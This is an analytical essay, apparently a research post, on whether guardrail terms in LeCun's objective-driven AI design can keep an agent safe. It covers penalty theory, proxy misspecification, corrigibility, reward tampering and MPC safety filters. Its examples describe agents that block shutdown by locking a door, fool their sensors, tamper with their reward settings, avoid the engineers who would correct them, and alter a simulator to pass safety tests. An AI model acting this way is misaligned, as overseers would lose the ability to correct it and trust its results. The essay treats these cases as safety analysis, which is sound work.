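In July 2024, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which gives a fuller account of how a safeguard might fail. He mentions his many debates with LeCun but addresses the essay to a range of opponents. Some of them believe that companies will design only well-behaved AI. Bengio answers that safety and profit sometimes conflict, as they did with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide.

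Bengio writes that nobody can give an AI a complete formal description of everything unacceptable, so developers give it an approximate safety specification, S, along with its main goal, G. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If G and S are hard to satisfy together, the AI has to search for a way to do both, and it is likely to find a reading that fits the wording of S but violates its intent. Bengio compares this to lawyers who maximize a client's profit within the law.

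The coffee robot can illustrate this too. Let S be an absolute ban on switching off or injuring people. The robot fetches the coffee while nobody is near the off switch. When someone walks towards the switch, it can lock the door, which injures nobody and lets it keep fetching coffee. The robot has obeyed S exactly as written, and because S is a hard constraint, it has not traded safety against coffee as it might under a soft penalty. Replacing penalties with constraints therefore doesn't answer Bengio's objection.

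LeCun's answer in 2019 would have been to add a rule about doors. Bengio grants that societies keep patching their laws as companies find loopholes, but doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a superintelligent system. He also notes that researchers have already detected signs of AI systems seeking self-preservation or control. This evidence slightly supports both sides, because the tendencies exist, as Bengio feared, but people found them while the systems were still weak enough to study, as LeCun predicted.

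Bengio worries in the essay that unwanted intentions are hard to detect because engineers do not directly design an AI's behaviour, only how it learns. This concern applies less to LeCun's design because people could read its guardrails, even if not its trained modules, though a readable rule can still contain a loophole.

Bengio also replies to the idea that good AIs would defeat bad ones, which LeCun had put forward in 2019 with his example of a specialized second machine. Bengio writes that the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and that a hostile AI could choose a weapon that favours the attacker, such as an engineered pathogen that spreads while the defenders are still looking for a cure.

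### Who changed position

Bengio's position changed the most. In 2019 he thought it was unclear whether people could handle misaligned objectives but reasonable to expect that they would, and he believed such machines were "not for tomorrow". By June 2023 he was telling The Hub that recent advances had changed his mind about superhuman AI. He attributed those advances to more computing power and data rather than new science. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he had known some of the safety arguments before ChatGPT but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his children's future. He had come to expect powerful AI sooner and to give more weight to arguments he already knew, but he did not report any new finding about objectives.

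Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. LeCun told The Hub that this was because Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and now thought it might be 20. LeCun had been slow to notice how far his fellow prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio, had moved. That spring he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither saw a significant probability of AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and that Hinton had called AI wiping out humanity "not inconceivable".

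Russell's and Zador's positions had barely changed by the end of the 2019 thread, although Zador agreed that aligning AI with human values was important and unsolved. LeCun has since turned his safeguard terms into a proposed architecture, but his view of the risk has not changed. In a later interview, while still at Meta, he again compared AI safety to aeroplane safety and recommended objective-driven systems, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

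## What theory says about adding guardrail terms to an objective

In 2019 LeCun argued that engineers could put safeguard terms into a machine's objective and add more whenever bad behaviour appeared. Optimization theory and newer work on AI objectives give conditions under which each of these steps works, at least for idealized agents.

### How large a penalty has to be

Under certain conditions, if the weight on a soft penalty is above some finite threshold, the plan with the lowest penalized cost is the same plan that a hard constraint would have selected. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact.

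Let f(x) be the task cost of a plan x, and let the rule be g(x) ≤ 0, so that a positive g measures how far the plan breaks the rule. The planner minimizes

f(x) + ρ × max(0, g(x))

According to *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), the weight ρ must be larger than the rule's Lagrange multiplier, or the largest multiplier if there are several rules. The multiplier is the rate at which the lowest achievable task cost falls when the rule is relaxed slightly.

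Suppose the tea robot can choose its distance d from the toddler as it passes. Each extra metre adds 4 points to the objective, because the longer route cools the tea, and the rule requires at least one metre. The robot then minimizes 4d + ρ × max(0, 1 − d), where ρ is the guardrail's weight. Reducing the distance from one metre to zero removes 4 points and adds ρ. With ρ = 3, the robot brushes past the child. With ρ = 5 or more, it passes at exactly one metre. The multiplier here is 4, and it depends on the task as well as the rule. If the owner cares twice as much about hot tea, each metre adds 8 points and a weight of 5 no longer protects the toddler. The threshold in the earlier two-plan example moved for the same reason.

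The proof in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) takes f(x) as the task cost of a plan and g(x) as the amount by which the plan breaks the rule. It assumes a multiplier λ for which f(x) + λg(x) is never below the task cost of the best plan that obeys the rule. Breaking the rule by g can then lower the task cost by at most λg. A penalty of ρg with ρ > λ is larger than that reduction, so any plan that breaks the rule has a higher total cost than the best plan that obeys it.

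Most of the difficulty is in the assumption that at least one plan obeys the rule and that the gain from a small violation stays in proportion to its size. *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control* (2026) includes a condition of this kind for control problems, which requires that the cost change no faster than some fixed rate just outside the permitted region. If a violation of size v saved √v points, no weight ρ would be large enough, because every violation smaller than 1/ρ² would still save more than its penalty.

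The shape of the penalty matters too. A designer might square the violation so that the penalty rises smoothly and a gradient can guide the search. The robot then minimizes 4d + ρ(1 − d)² and passes 2/ρ metres too close, which is 40 centimetres for ρ = 5 and 2 centimetres for ρ = 100. A larger ρ shrinks the violation but never eliminates it. Control engineers therefore usually add a linear term, according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, which also warns that making this term very large can do harm.

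Finding the right weight is hard even in an industrial plant. The weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all the states the controller might start from, and *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) calls computing this "not straightforward". The paper instead looks for the weight at which the optimizer can no longer detect changes in the original cost. A household robot would meet far more varied states than a plant controller does, and its users would keep giving it new tasks, each with its own multiplier.

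The penalties discussed so far are zero while the plan obeys the rule. Designers often use a simpler method, adding the measured quantity itself, such as a toxicity score, with a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this can fail at every weight. In their example, the planner picks x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x, while sin x must stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is x = π/6, with a task cost of 0.87. For any weight below 1, the planner picks x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it picks x = 0, which is far more cautious than the rule requires and raises the task cost to 1. At a weight of exactly 1, these two wrong answers tie. The method works for convex problems, where the cost surface is a single bowl, but planning with a neural world model is rarely convex.

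LeCun gives no formula for a guardrail, so his could be either a constraint or a weighted term in the objective. Ramirez and his colleagues also argue that a constraint sets a level anyone can check, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the rule just as surely but can pass for routine tuning. In LeCun's design, the configurator adjusts the weights for each task.

### When the objective leaves something out

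The exact-penalty result takes the list of rules as given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when the list is incomplete. They work with utility, a score where higher is better, and their model has four parts:

1. The state of the world has L attributes that people value, and people's true utility rises with each of them.
2. The attributes share limited resources. Once the resources are in full use, raising one attribute means lowering another.
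3. Designers give the robot a proxy, a stand-in for true utility, that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
4. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it can improve it no further.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and get a better score, so the state would not be final.

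For example, suppose people value two things, x and y, and their true utility is √x + √y. The budget limits x + y to at most 10. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, and the proxy counts only x.

| State | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Unused budget gone | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The robot makes people better off while there is unused budget. After that, it can raise x only by taking from y, and true utility falls even though the proxy keeps rising.

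People still end up slightly better off than they began, so the first theorem alone doesn't imply disaster. The second theorem implies that optimization will push utility below any given level if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall very low. Replacing the square roots with logarithms illustrates this. True utility, now ln x + ln y, starts at 1.39, is about zero when y has fallen to 0.1, and keeps falling without limit as y approaches zero. Here y represents something people can't do without, such as breathable air.

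Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a content feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

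Two of the assumptions fit LeCun's planner badly. One is that the system can always improve its objective. His task cost measures distance from a goal, so a robot that has reached its goal has nothing left to improve. If the goal in the example were x = 8, the robot would stop at the best point on its path. A goal of x = 9.5 would leave true utility at 3.79, so stopping helps most when reaching the goal takes little from whatever the designers forgot. The other doubtful assumption is that everything people value competes for the same resources. A robot that goes behind the sofa takes nothing from the toddler. For a small errand in a house, I expect the robot couldn't affect most of what people value. The theorem is more worrying for a system that runs a power grid or a company, where most valued things depend on the same money, land or energy.

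### Adding terms as faults appear

A designer who sees y collapsing can add a guardrail that keeps it at 1 or more. The robot then stops at x = 9 and y = 1, where true utility is 4.00, compared with 3.16 without the guardrail.

Now suppose people also value a third thing, z, which nobody listed and which shares the same budget. True utility is √x + √y + √z, and the world starts with 2 of each, so utility starts at 4.24. With the guardrail on y, the robot ends at x = 9, y = 1 and z = 0. Utility falls to 4.00, which leaves people worse off than before the robot started. The guardrail still protects y as its designer intended, but it does nothing to protect z.

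LeCun would reply by adding a guardrail for z as well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but object that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They imagine an AI that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. Each trick has an obvious patch, but the designers would have needed both patches in place before a blackout.

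They turn this into a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V₀)

Here p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. V† is the lowest acceptable performance, and V₀ is the performance when an agent optimizes an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much information it takes to get from V₀ to V†. The factor 1/p appears because the best outcome may be unattainable, so the objective must also rank many alternatives correctly.

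Marklund and his colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which would be hopeless. I think this overstates what their formula implies, because D counts only the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. With V† at 0.5, V₀ at one in a million and p at one in a billion, D is about 9 bits and the bound is about 1.1 gigabytes, still roughly half a million pages of text. No team will write that many guardrails by hand, though people already collect larger data sets to train models.

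The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but a real rule such as "keep hot liquid a metre away from people" covers an enormous number of outcomes at once. A second version of the theorem lets outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and the paper argues that the number of alternatives can stay just as large. Whether a few hundred written rules could ever be enough depends on how neatly human values fall into such groups, which the theorem doesn't establish.

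The theorem covers LeCun's cost because that cost scores states rather than actions. Scoring every state along the way, as his slides propose, would still fall under the theorem, since an outcome in this theory can be a whole history. The theorem would not cover a ban on an action regardless of its results.

The same paper has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information in it can do some good if the agent optimizes it only weakly. In the two-value example, this means stopping near x = 8. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for general-purpose AI and argues for a limit on optimization, because nobody can locate the turning point beforehand. But this also makes it hard to know where to set the limit. I could find the turning point in the example only because I had written down the true utility.

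### Updating the objective and limiting impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to an objective that never changes. They also consider a case in which people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot ruins an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from ignored attributes only what it needs to improve the proxy. People must then include in the proxy the attributes for which one more unit of resources would currently add the most utility. Close to the current state, every gain in such a proxy also raises utility.

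In the two-value example, people would let the robot raise x to 8, notice that y had become scarcer, and switch the proxy to y. The robot would then move resources back, and true utility would reach its maximum of 4.47 at x = 5 and y = 5. If people checked again only after the robot had finished, they would find x = 0 and y = 10, with utility back at 3.16.

A proof supports LeCun's plan of correcting the objective, under three conditions. People must know what they value most at each moment, including things they never listed before. The robot must change the world slowly enough that little changes between checks. It must also not stop people from changing its objective.

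*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to meet the last condition. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block updates without giving anything up, and pursues that predicted reward one step at a time, so it gains nothing by actually blocking an update. Hudson reports that this made agents accept changes in simple grid worlds, and that it also worked on language models as an instruction in the prompt. If the ban on outside changes to LeCun's intrinsic cost also covered its designers, nobody could update the guardrails.

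The other remedy is an impact limit, a rule that the robot must leave everything outside its task as it found it. If the robot in the example has to keep y at 2, it stops at x = 8, with true utility at 4.24. If the unlisted z is included and the robot has to keep both y and z at 2, it stops at x = 6 and true utility rises from 4.24 to 5.28. The impact limit has an advantage over guardrails for particular harms because it protects z even though nobody has thought about what z is worth.

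But the robot still has to know what to leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a difficult problem because the set of attributes to protect is probably large and unknown. Their model also includes nothing that changes by itself. In a living room, the toddler moves, so a robot that tried to keep everything as it was would have to tell its own effects from the child's. According to their last result, combining impact limits with regular updates leads to the best possible state, but only if the conditions of both methods hold.

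### Ranking safety above the task

If no finite weight is certain to be large enough, designers can instead give safety strict priority over the task. The planner then compares plans on safety first and uses the task cost only to break ties. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that obeying a shutdown command must have strict priority over task success. On an ordinary utility scale, enough small gains add up to more than any large one, so some amount of task success will outweigh the penalty for disobeying. A strict ordering prevents this because no amount of task success can outweigh that penalty.

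With the guardrail ranked first, the tea robot would never cross the rug while the garden was open, however cold the tea got. But lower-ranked criteria matter only when plans tie on the first. If the first criterion were the exact probability of scalding someone, two plans would almost never tie. The robot would let the tea go cold to cut the risk by one in a billion, and would probably stay in the kitchen. The top criteria therefore have to be coarse, such as whether the risk is below a set limit.

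The most detailed proposal comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility terms, in this order:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
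3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a varied set of other goals.
5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, which must stay between −B and B.

The agent still maximizes a weighted sum. Because every term has a limited range, Nayebi can choose weights far enough apart that the sum behaves like a strict ordering. With α₁ to α₅ for the weights and c for the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, the conditions are:

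α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

For B = 10 and c = 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 2 × 73 = 146 points on deference. It can lose at most 145 on everything else combined, so waiting always scores higher. If the task could be worth 11 instead of 10, the first and third conditions would fail. As in the exact-penalty result, the weights needed depend on the size of the task's rewards, and keeping the terms in separate modules doesn't change that.

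Nayebi's first theorem covers a single-round game in which the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task. Under this ordering, only the low-impact term or an alert person who refuses approval could protect a value that nobody listed.

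The second theorem covers terms that the agent has learned imperfectly. The chance of a failure is then at most a constant times the total error, where the constant depends on how far the weights exceed their minimums. In the abstract, this error is a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. Such a bound is much harder to achieve, because a learned model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in an unusual situation, like the robot that mistakes a toddler for a cushion.

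For tasks with many steps, the guarantee becomes very weak. Nayebi uses a discount factor γ, so a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, and requires each safety margin to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later. He notes that for γ of one half or more, raising the top weight isn't enough, and suggests capping the rewards. The low-impact term makes the requirement stricter, because its margin can't exceed α₄, while the conditions on the weights make the four safety weights add up to more than 4.5 times α₄. It follows that the theorem applies as stated only if γ is below 0.1, so that a reward one step later counts for less than a tenth as much. At such values, the bound on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

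Nayebi would hardwire the five terms, as LeCun would hardwire his guardrails, but also considers an attacker who overwrites the terms. No algorithm can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but it is feasible to check whether an agent will misbehave within a limited number of steps.

Obedience also doesn't make an agent useful. Nayebi proves that an agent does people no harm on average if they switch it off whenever they should expect its action to turn out worse than a shutdown, and if an immediate shutdown would itself do no harm on average. He also gives an example in which the person approves every request, so the agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and then carries out an action worth −2.

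## What a separate, fixed objective does and does not control

For more than a decade, theorists have studied idealized agents with separate, fixed objectives. They found conditions under which such an agent has no reason to fool its sensors or rewrite its objective. Those conditions are the best case for LeCun's design. The same research also shows why an agent might stop people from correcting its objective. It covers few of the trained parts that would surround a guardrail in LeCun's design.

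### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

A robot can satisfy a badly written guardrail without protecting anyone. If the rule adds a 20-point penalty whenever the camera image shows a person within a metre of the tea, the robot can avoid the penalty by pointing its camera at the ceiling. In 2011, Ring and Orseau described a general version of this problem, in which an agent can alter its own observations using a "delusion box". They argued that an agent whose reward or goal depends only on its observations will use the box.

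In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a two-step remedy. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the states in that model.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a switch-like variable that holds its position for four time steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct guess of the next position. It can see the switch through a sensor, so it gets three of every four guesses right and the fourth right half the time, for an average of 0.875. It can also override the sensor with any reading. If the score compared the guess with the sensor reading, the agent could feed its own guess to the sensor and score 1 every time. Hibbard's score instead compares the guess with the switch itself, as the agent's model represents it. If the agent overrides the sensor, it can no longer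 see the switch, and its average falls to 0.5.

LeCun's cost is computed from the state that perception estimates or the world model predicts. If a tea robot turned its camera away from a toddler on the rug, it should still predict that the toddler is there, so turning the camera wouldn't lower the guardrail cost. This is an advantage over a rule applied directly to raw images.

Hibbard proved for one small example that the agent leaves its sensor alone if it has already learned the right model, and he argued the same for the switch. He did not prove it for a broad class of agents. The protection also depends on the agent needing new information, so it disappears in a world the agent can already predict perfectly.

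Designers have to write the objective before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the objective refers to, such as a particular person's health. Hibbard acknowledged that the description might match nothing in the learned model, and that what it matches might change as the agent keeps learning.

### Why a planner might protect its objective

An agent could also cheat by changing the objective itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies both kinds of cheating and illustrates this one with a small grid world.

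The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine what a rock and a diamond are worth. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. If it steps on a setting's tile, that setting flips. The best plan depends on how the agent judges the future:

| How the agent judges a plan | What it does |
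|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive, under whatever settings apply at the time | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current settings, foreseeing that new settings would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its current settings, as if they would guide all its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

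An agent that judges plans by its current objective has no reason to change itself to pursue a different one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that would let it set its own utility to the maximum forever. It doesn't use the bug because its current utility counts wins, and it would win fewer games afterwards.

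The same reasoning applies when the designers want to make the change. The 2016 paper lists as a drawback that the agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in the original utility function.

Suppose the tea robot's route behind the sofa passes one and a half metres from the toddler, and an engineer is waiting in the hall to raise the guardrail's minimum distance from one metre to two. The robot would then have to make its next delivery through the garden, which scores 30 points under its current cost, compared with 5 for the route behind the sofa. A planner that foresees this can lower its expected cost by 25 points by staying out of the hall. A planner that assumes it will also choose the next route using its current cost expects 5 points either way, so it has no reason to avoid the engineer.

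Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of the last kind in the table has no reason to influence its objective if the objective affects the world only through the agent's actions and the score depends only on the state of the world. The first condition fails if, for example, people can read the objective and use it to decide whether to trust the agent. The agent might then change its objective to look cooperative. A drawback of the agent's indifference is that it won't protect its objective from accidental damage.

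LeCun doesn't say which kind of planner he has in mind. In the planning steps he describes, the actor chooses a whole sequence of actions to minimize the current cost function, as if that function would apply to all of them. This resembles the agent that accepts correction, which counts in favour of the design.

The critic could reverse this. It learns from the costs that followed each state, including those that arose after an engineer changed the objective. If visits from engineers tend to precede long detours and a low battery, which LeCun's intrinsic cost would count as hunger, the critic should learn to give a high cost to states with an engineer nearby. The planner would then avoid engineers without representing its own objective. Nobody has tested this in LeCun's design, but Everitt and his colleagues cite analyses of learning algorithms that suggest a similar effect. Algorithms that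 learn from the actions an agent actually takes may automatically account for future changes of objective, while algorithms that assume the best action at every later step may not.

### Immutable and correctable

LeCun has called for objectives that people can correct, but also for an intrinsic cost that can't be changed from outside. Designers could satisfy both by keeping a key to the intrinsic cost module and blocking all other changes, including those made by training. But anyone who obtained the key, such as a thief or an owner who wants a task done sooner, could remove a guardrail.

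A lock also doesn't stop a robot from staying out of the hall. Everitt and his colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they look for designs that remove the incentive to interfere.

One of these designs gives up the fixed objective. The agent treats the right objective as unknown and what people tell it as evidence, much as Russell proposed in the 2019 debate. In the grid world, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. But such an agent might forcefully interrogate people to learn more, or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. The design also lacks the main selling point of LeCun's proposal, a rule that people can read and that does not change. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that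 people could switch the learning off and hold the objective fixed if the learning caused problems.

All these results concern an agent's reasons for changing its objective or its inputs. They don't explain how to write a good objective, as Everitt and his colleagues acknowledge.

### The trained parts around a guardrail

Even if the guardrail's formula never changes, other parts of the system determine its inputs and how much its output counts. LeCun's paper specifies which parts are trained. The other entries in this table are inferences from his description, because nobody has built the whole system.

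| Part | Fixed or learned | Who can inspect it | How it could undo a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail term | Fixed | Anyone with the code | The rule omits a kind of harm |
| Configurator | Learned, by a method LeCun leaves open | Engineers can log the weights it sets, but not easily its reasons | It lowers the guardrail's weight or tunes perception to ignore people |
| Perception | Learned | Specialists can test which facts its summaries contain | It takes the toddler for a cushion |
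| World model | Learned | Engineers can compare its predictions with events | It wrongly predicts that the toddler will move away |
| Critic | Learned | Engineers can look up its estimate for any state | It credits a dangerous route with later benefits |
| Short-term memory | Stored records, perhaps with trained retrieval | Engineers can read the recorded costs | It holds a harm that perception missed as a cost of zero, and the critic learns from it |
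| Planning search | Usually written by people, but a trained policy may supply its starting point | Engineers can log the plans it compares | It misses the safe plan, or finds one that exploits an error elsewhere |
| Mode-1 policy | Learned | Testers can observe its actions, but there is no plan to read | It acts without computing the cost |

The configurator can disable a guardrail without changing its weight. LeCun also wants it to make perception extract the information relevant to the task. For a delivery, that might be the cup, the table and the floor between them. If perception leaves out a toddler, the guardrail meant to protect the toddler keeps its full weight but has no effect. LeCun's suggestion that the configurator should change only the weights of intrinsic terms doesn't prevent this. Designers could require perception to report whatever information the guardrails use, regardless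 of the task.

Retraining causes a different problem because it can change what a fixed formula means. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. A model might express 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, express the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An objective computed directly from these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. If the first number had been the chance that a person is near the cup, the guardrail would now penalise the robot for keeping its distance.

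LeCun's formula is immutable, so engineers cannot update it along with the model. Freezing the model would avoid the problem, but the robot could then never learn to recognize anything new. Engineers could instead retrain the small networks that recover chosen facts from the summary, so that the guardrail always receives a distance in metres, but the guardrail would then depend on another trained part. An agent that foresees the effect of retraining may also have reason to preserve its old model, just as it may have reason to preserve its objective.

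Training could also make the robot fail to detect danger. LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the actor, the world model and perception, for learning as well as planning. If engineers train perception to lower the guardrail cost, it may learn to stop detecting toddlers, since that would lower the cost. This would remove the advantage of Hibbard's scheme even if the robot never chose to deceive itself. Engineers could prevent this by training perception and the world model only on how well they predict.

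Designers train the Mode-1 policy to copy planned actions by measuring how far its actions differ from them. Unless they choose that measure carefully, a five-centimetre error counts the same beside a child as in an empty hall. The policy can also go out of date. If the designers add a guardrail for kitchen knives, a policy trained on earlier plans will carry knives as before until someone retrains it. LeCun promises that designers can add terms later, but to do so they must find and retrain every policy that the new term affects.

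### The comparison with self-driving cars

Ivan Vendrov's essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, written soon after the 2022 paper, is more favourable. Vendrov argues that separate modules make the system much easier to understand. Because it plans explicitly, every planned action can be traced to the system's prediction that it would lead to a low-cost state. If engineers can work out what the world model's states mean, they can read a plan and reject it before the robot moves. He grants that a powerful enough agent could learn to get around such checks, but thinks the structure gives the defenders a big advantage.

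This advantage applies only to planned actions, because a Mode-1 action has no plan to read. One commenter under the essay objects that the world model is still a mass of learned numbers, so people may not understand what the cost refers to. Vendrov replies that decoding a predicted state may be hard but should be much easier than decoding an aim from the inner workings of a policy network. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that people could decode the states well enough to rely on the check.

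He is less optimistic about predicting how the whole system will behave. Engineers can understand and debug the parts of a self-driving car separately, but the interactions between them still require massive and continuing investment in testing and backup systems across a wide range of environments. He expects the same here, because most safety-relevant behaviour will emerge from interactions.

This can happen with the tea robot. The route across the rug has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 20, and the route behind the sofa costs 5. Suppose the configurator halves the guardrail's weight, and the critic has learned that fast deliveries earn praise. LeCun allows negative costs for pleasure, so the critic might add −8 to the cost of the rug route. That route would then cost 4, and the robot would take it.

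| Change | Total across the rug | Total behind the sofa | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 5 | Behind the sofa |
| Guardrail weight halved | 12 | 5 | Behind the sofa |
| Critic credits the rug | 14 | 5 | Behind the sofa |
| Both | 4 | 5 | Across the rug |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see the robot take the safe route. Eight parts make 28 pairs to test, before counting larger combinations or different rooms. Vendrov cites a rule of thumb from computing that each additional nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost a thousand times as much. He concludes that safety would depend mostly on how much power the people deploying the system give it, how far ahead they let it plan and how well they check its plans.

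Vendrov also doubts that the modules would keep to their separate roles. Depending on the training, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies. For example, a configurator trained on successful deliveries could in effect choose the route through the weights it sets and the facts it passes on, and the cost would no longer explain the choice. Another commenter is moderately optimistic that narrow training can keep a world model to prediction. This is harder for the configurator, which adjusts all the other modules, and Vendrov expects that it would have to be trained together with them.

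## What control engineering has achieved with hard constraints

LeCun's planner is a form of model predictive control (MPC), and engineers can prove that some MPC systems never break a safety rule. The proofs need three things that his 2022 design does not include: rules that every plan must obey, a safe state in which every plan must end, and a limit on how wrong the model can be.

### Why every plan has to end somewhere safe

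An MPC planner with hard constraints looks for the cheapest sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that meets four conditions:

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ): each state follows from the one before it, according to the model f.
- xᵢ ∈ X: no state breaks a safety rule, such as "stay on the road". Engineers call this a state constraint.
- uᵢ ∈ U: no action asks for more than the motors and brakes can deliver.
- x_N ∈ S: the last state of the plan lies in the terminal safe set.

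The fourth condition is needed because a planner looks only a limited way ahead. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and plans one second ahead. When it is 25 metres from the wall, a plan to keep driving at the same speed breaks no rule, since the plan ends with the car 5 metres short of the wall. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it is already certain to crash.

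The terminal safe set consists of states from which a known backup controller can satisfy the constraints forever. For the car, these could be the states in which it is standing still. Such a set gives the planner what *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls recursive feasibility: if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The proof in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) reuses the old plan. Once the car has carried out the first action of a 60-step plan, the other 59 still lead to the terminal set. Adding one step in which the backup controller keeps the car there gives a new 60-step plan that satisfies every constraint, which the planner can use if it doesn't find a better one.

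A small terminal set restricts what the controller can do. If the car must be stationary at the end of every two-second plan, it can never drive faster than 10 metres per second. Larger sets are less restrictive, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls them "extremely challenging (if not impossible) to compute" for nonlinear systems, and adds that the standard guarantee assumes a perfect model and no disturbances. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), when no plan meets the terminal condition, engineers sometimes replace it with a heavy penalty and hope that the system can meet it again later.

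LeCun's critic, if well trained, would assign a high cost to a car speeding towards a wall 5 metres away. But its estimate is only one term in a sum of costs, and a low estimate doesn't prove that the car can still stop.

### A filter that changes actions as little as possible

A safety filter leaves the task to some other controller and only checks the actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let any controller propose an action u_L, whether it is a learned policy or a human driver. Their predictive safety filter then solves this problem:

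minimize ‖u_L − u₀‖, subject to the four conditions above

The filter looks for a backup plan that ends in the terminal safe set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. This closeness objective replaces the task cost. If a backup plan can start with the proposed action, the machine carries out that action unchanged. Otherwise it carries out the closest action that has a backup plan. If the filter finds no new backup plan at a later step, it follows the rest of the previous one.

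Such a filter could fix two weaknesses in LeCun's design. It would check Mode-1 actions too if it were placed just before the motors. The configurator also couldn't weaken a rule by lowering its weight, because a hard constraint has no weight.

Another kind of filter looks only at the present moment. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. An action u is acceptable if

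ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

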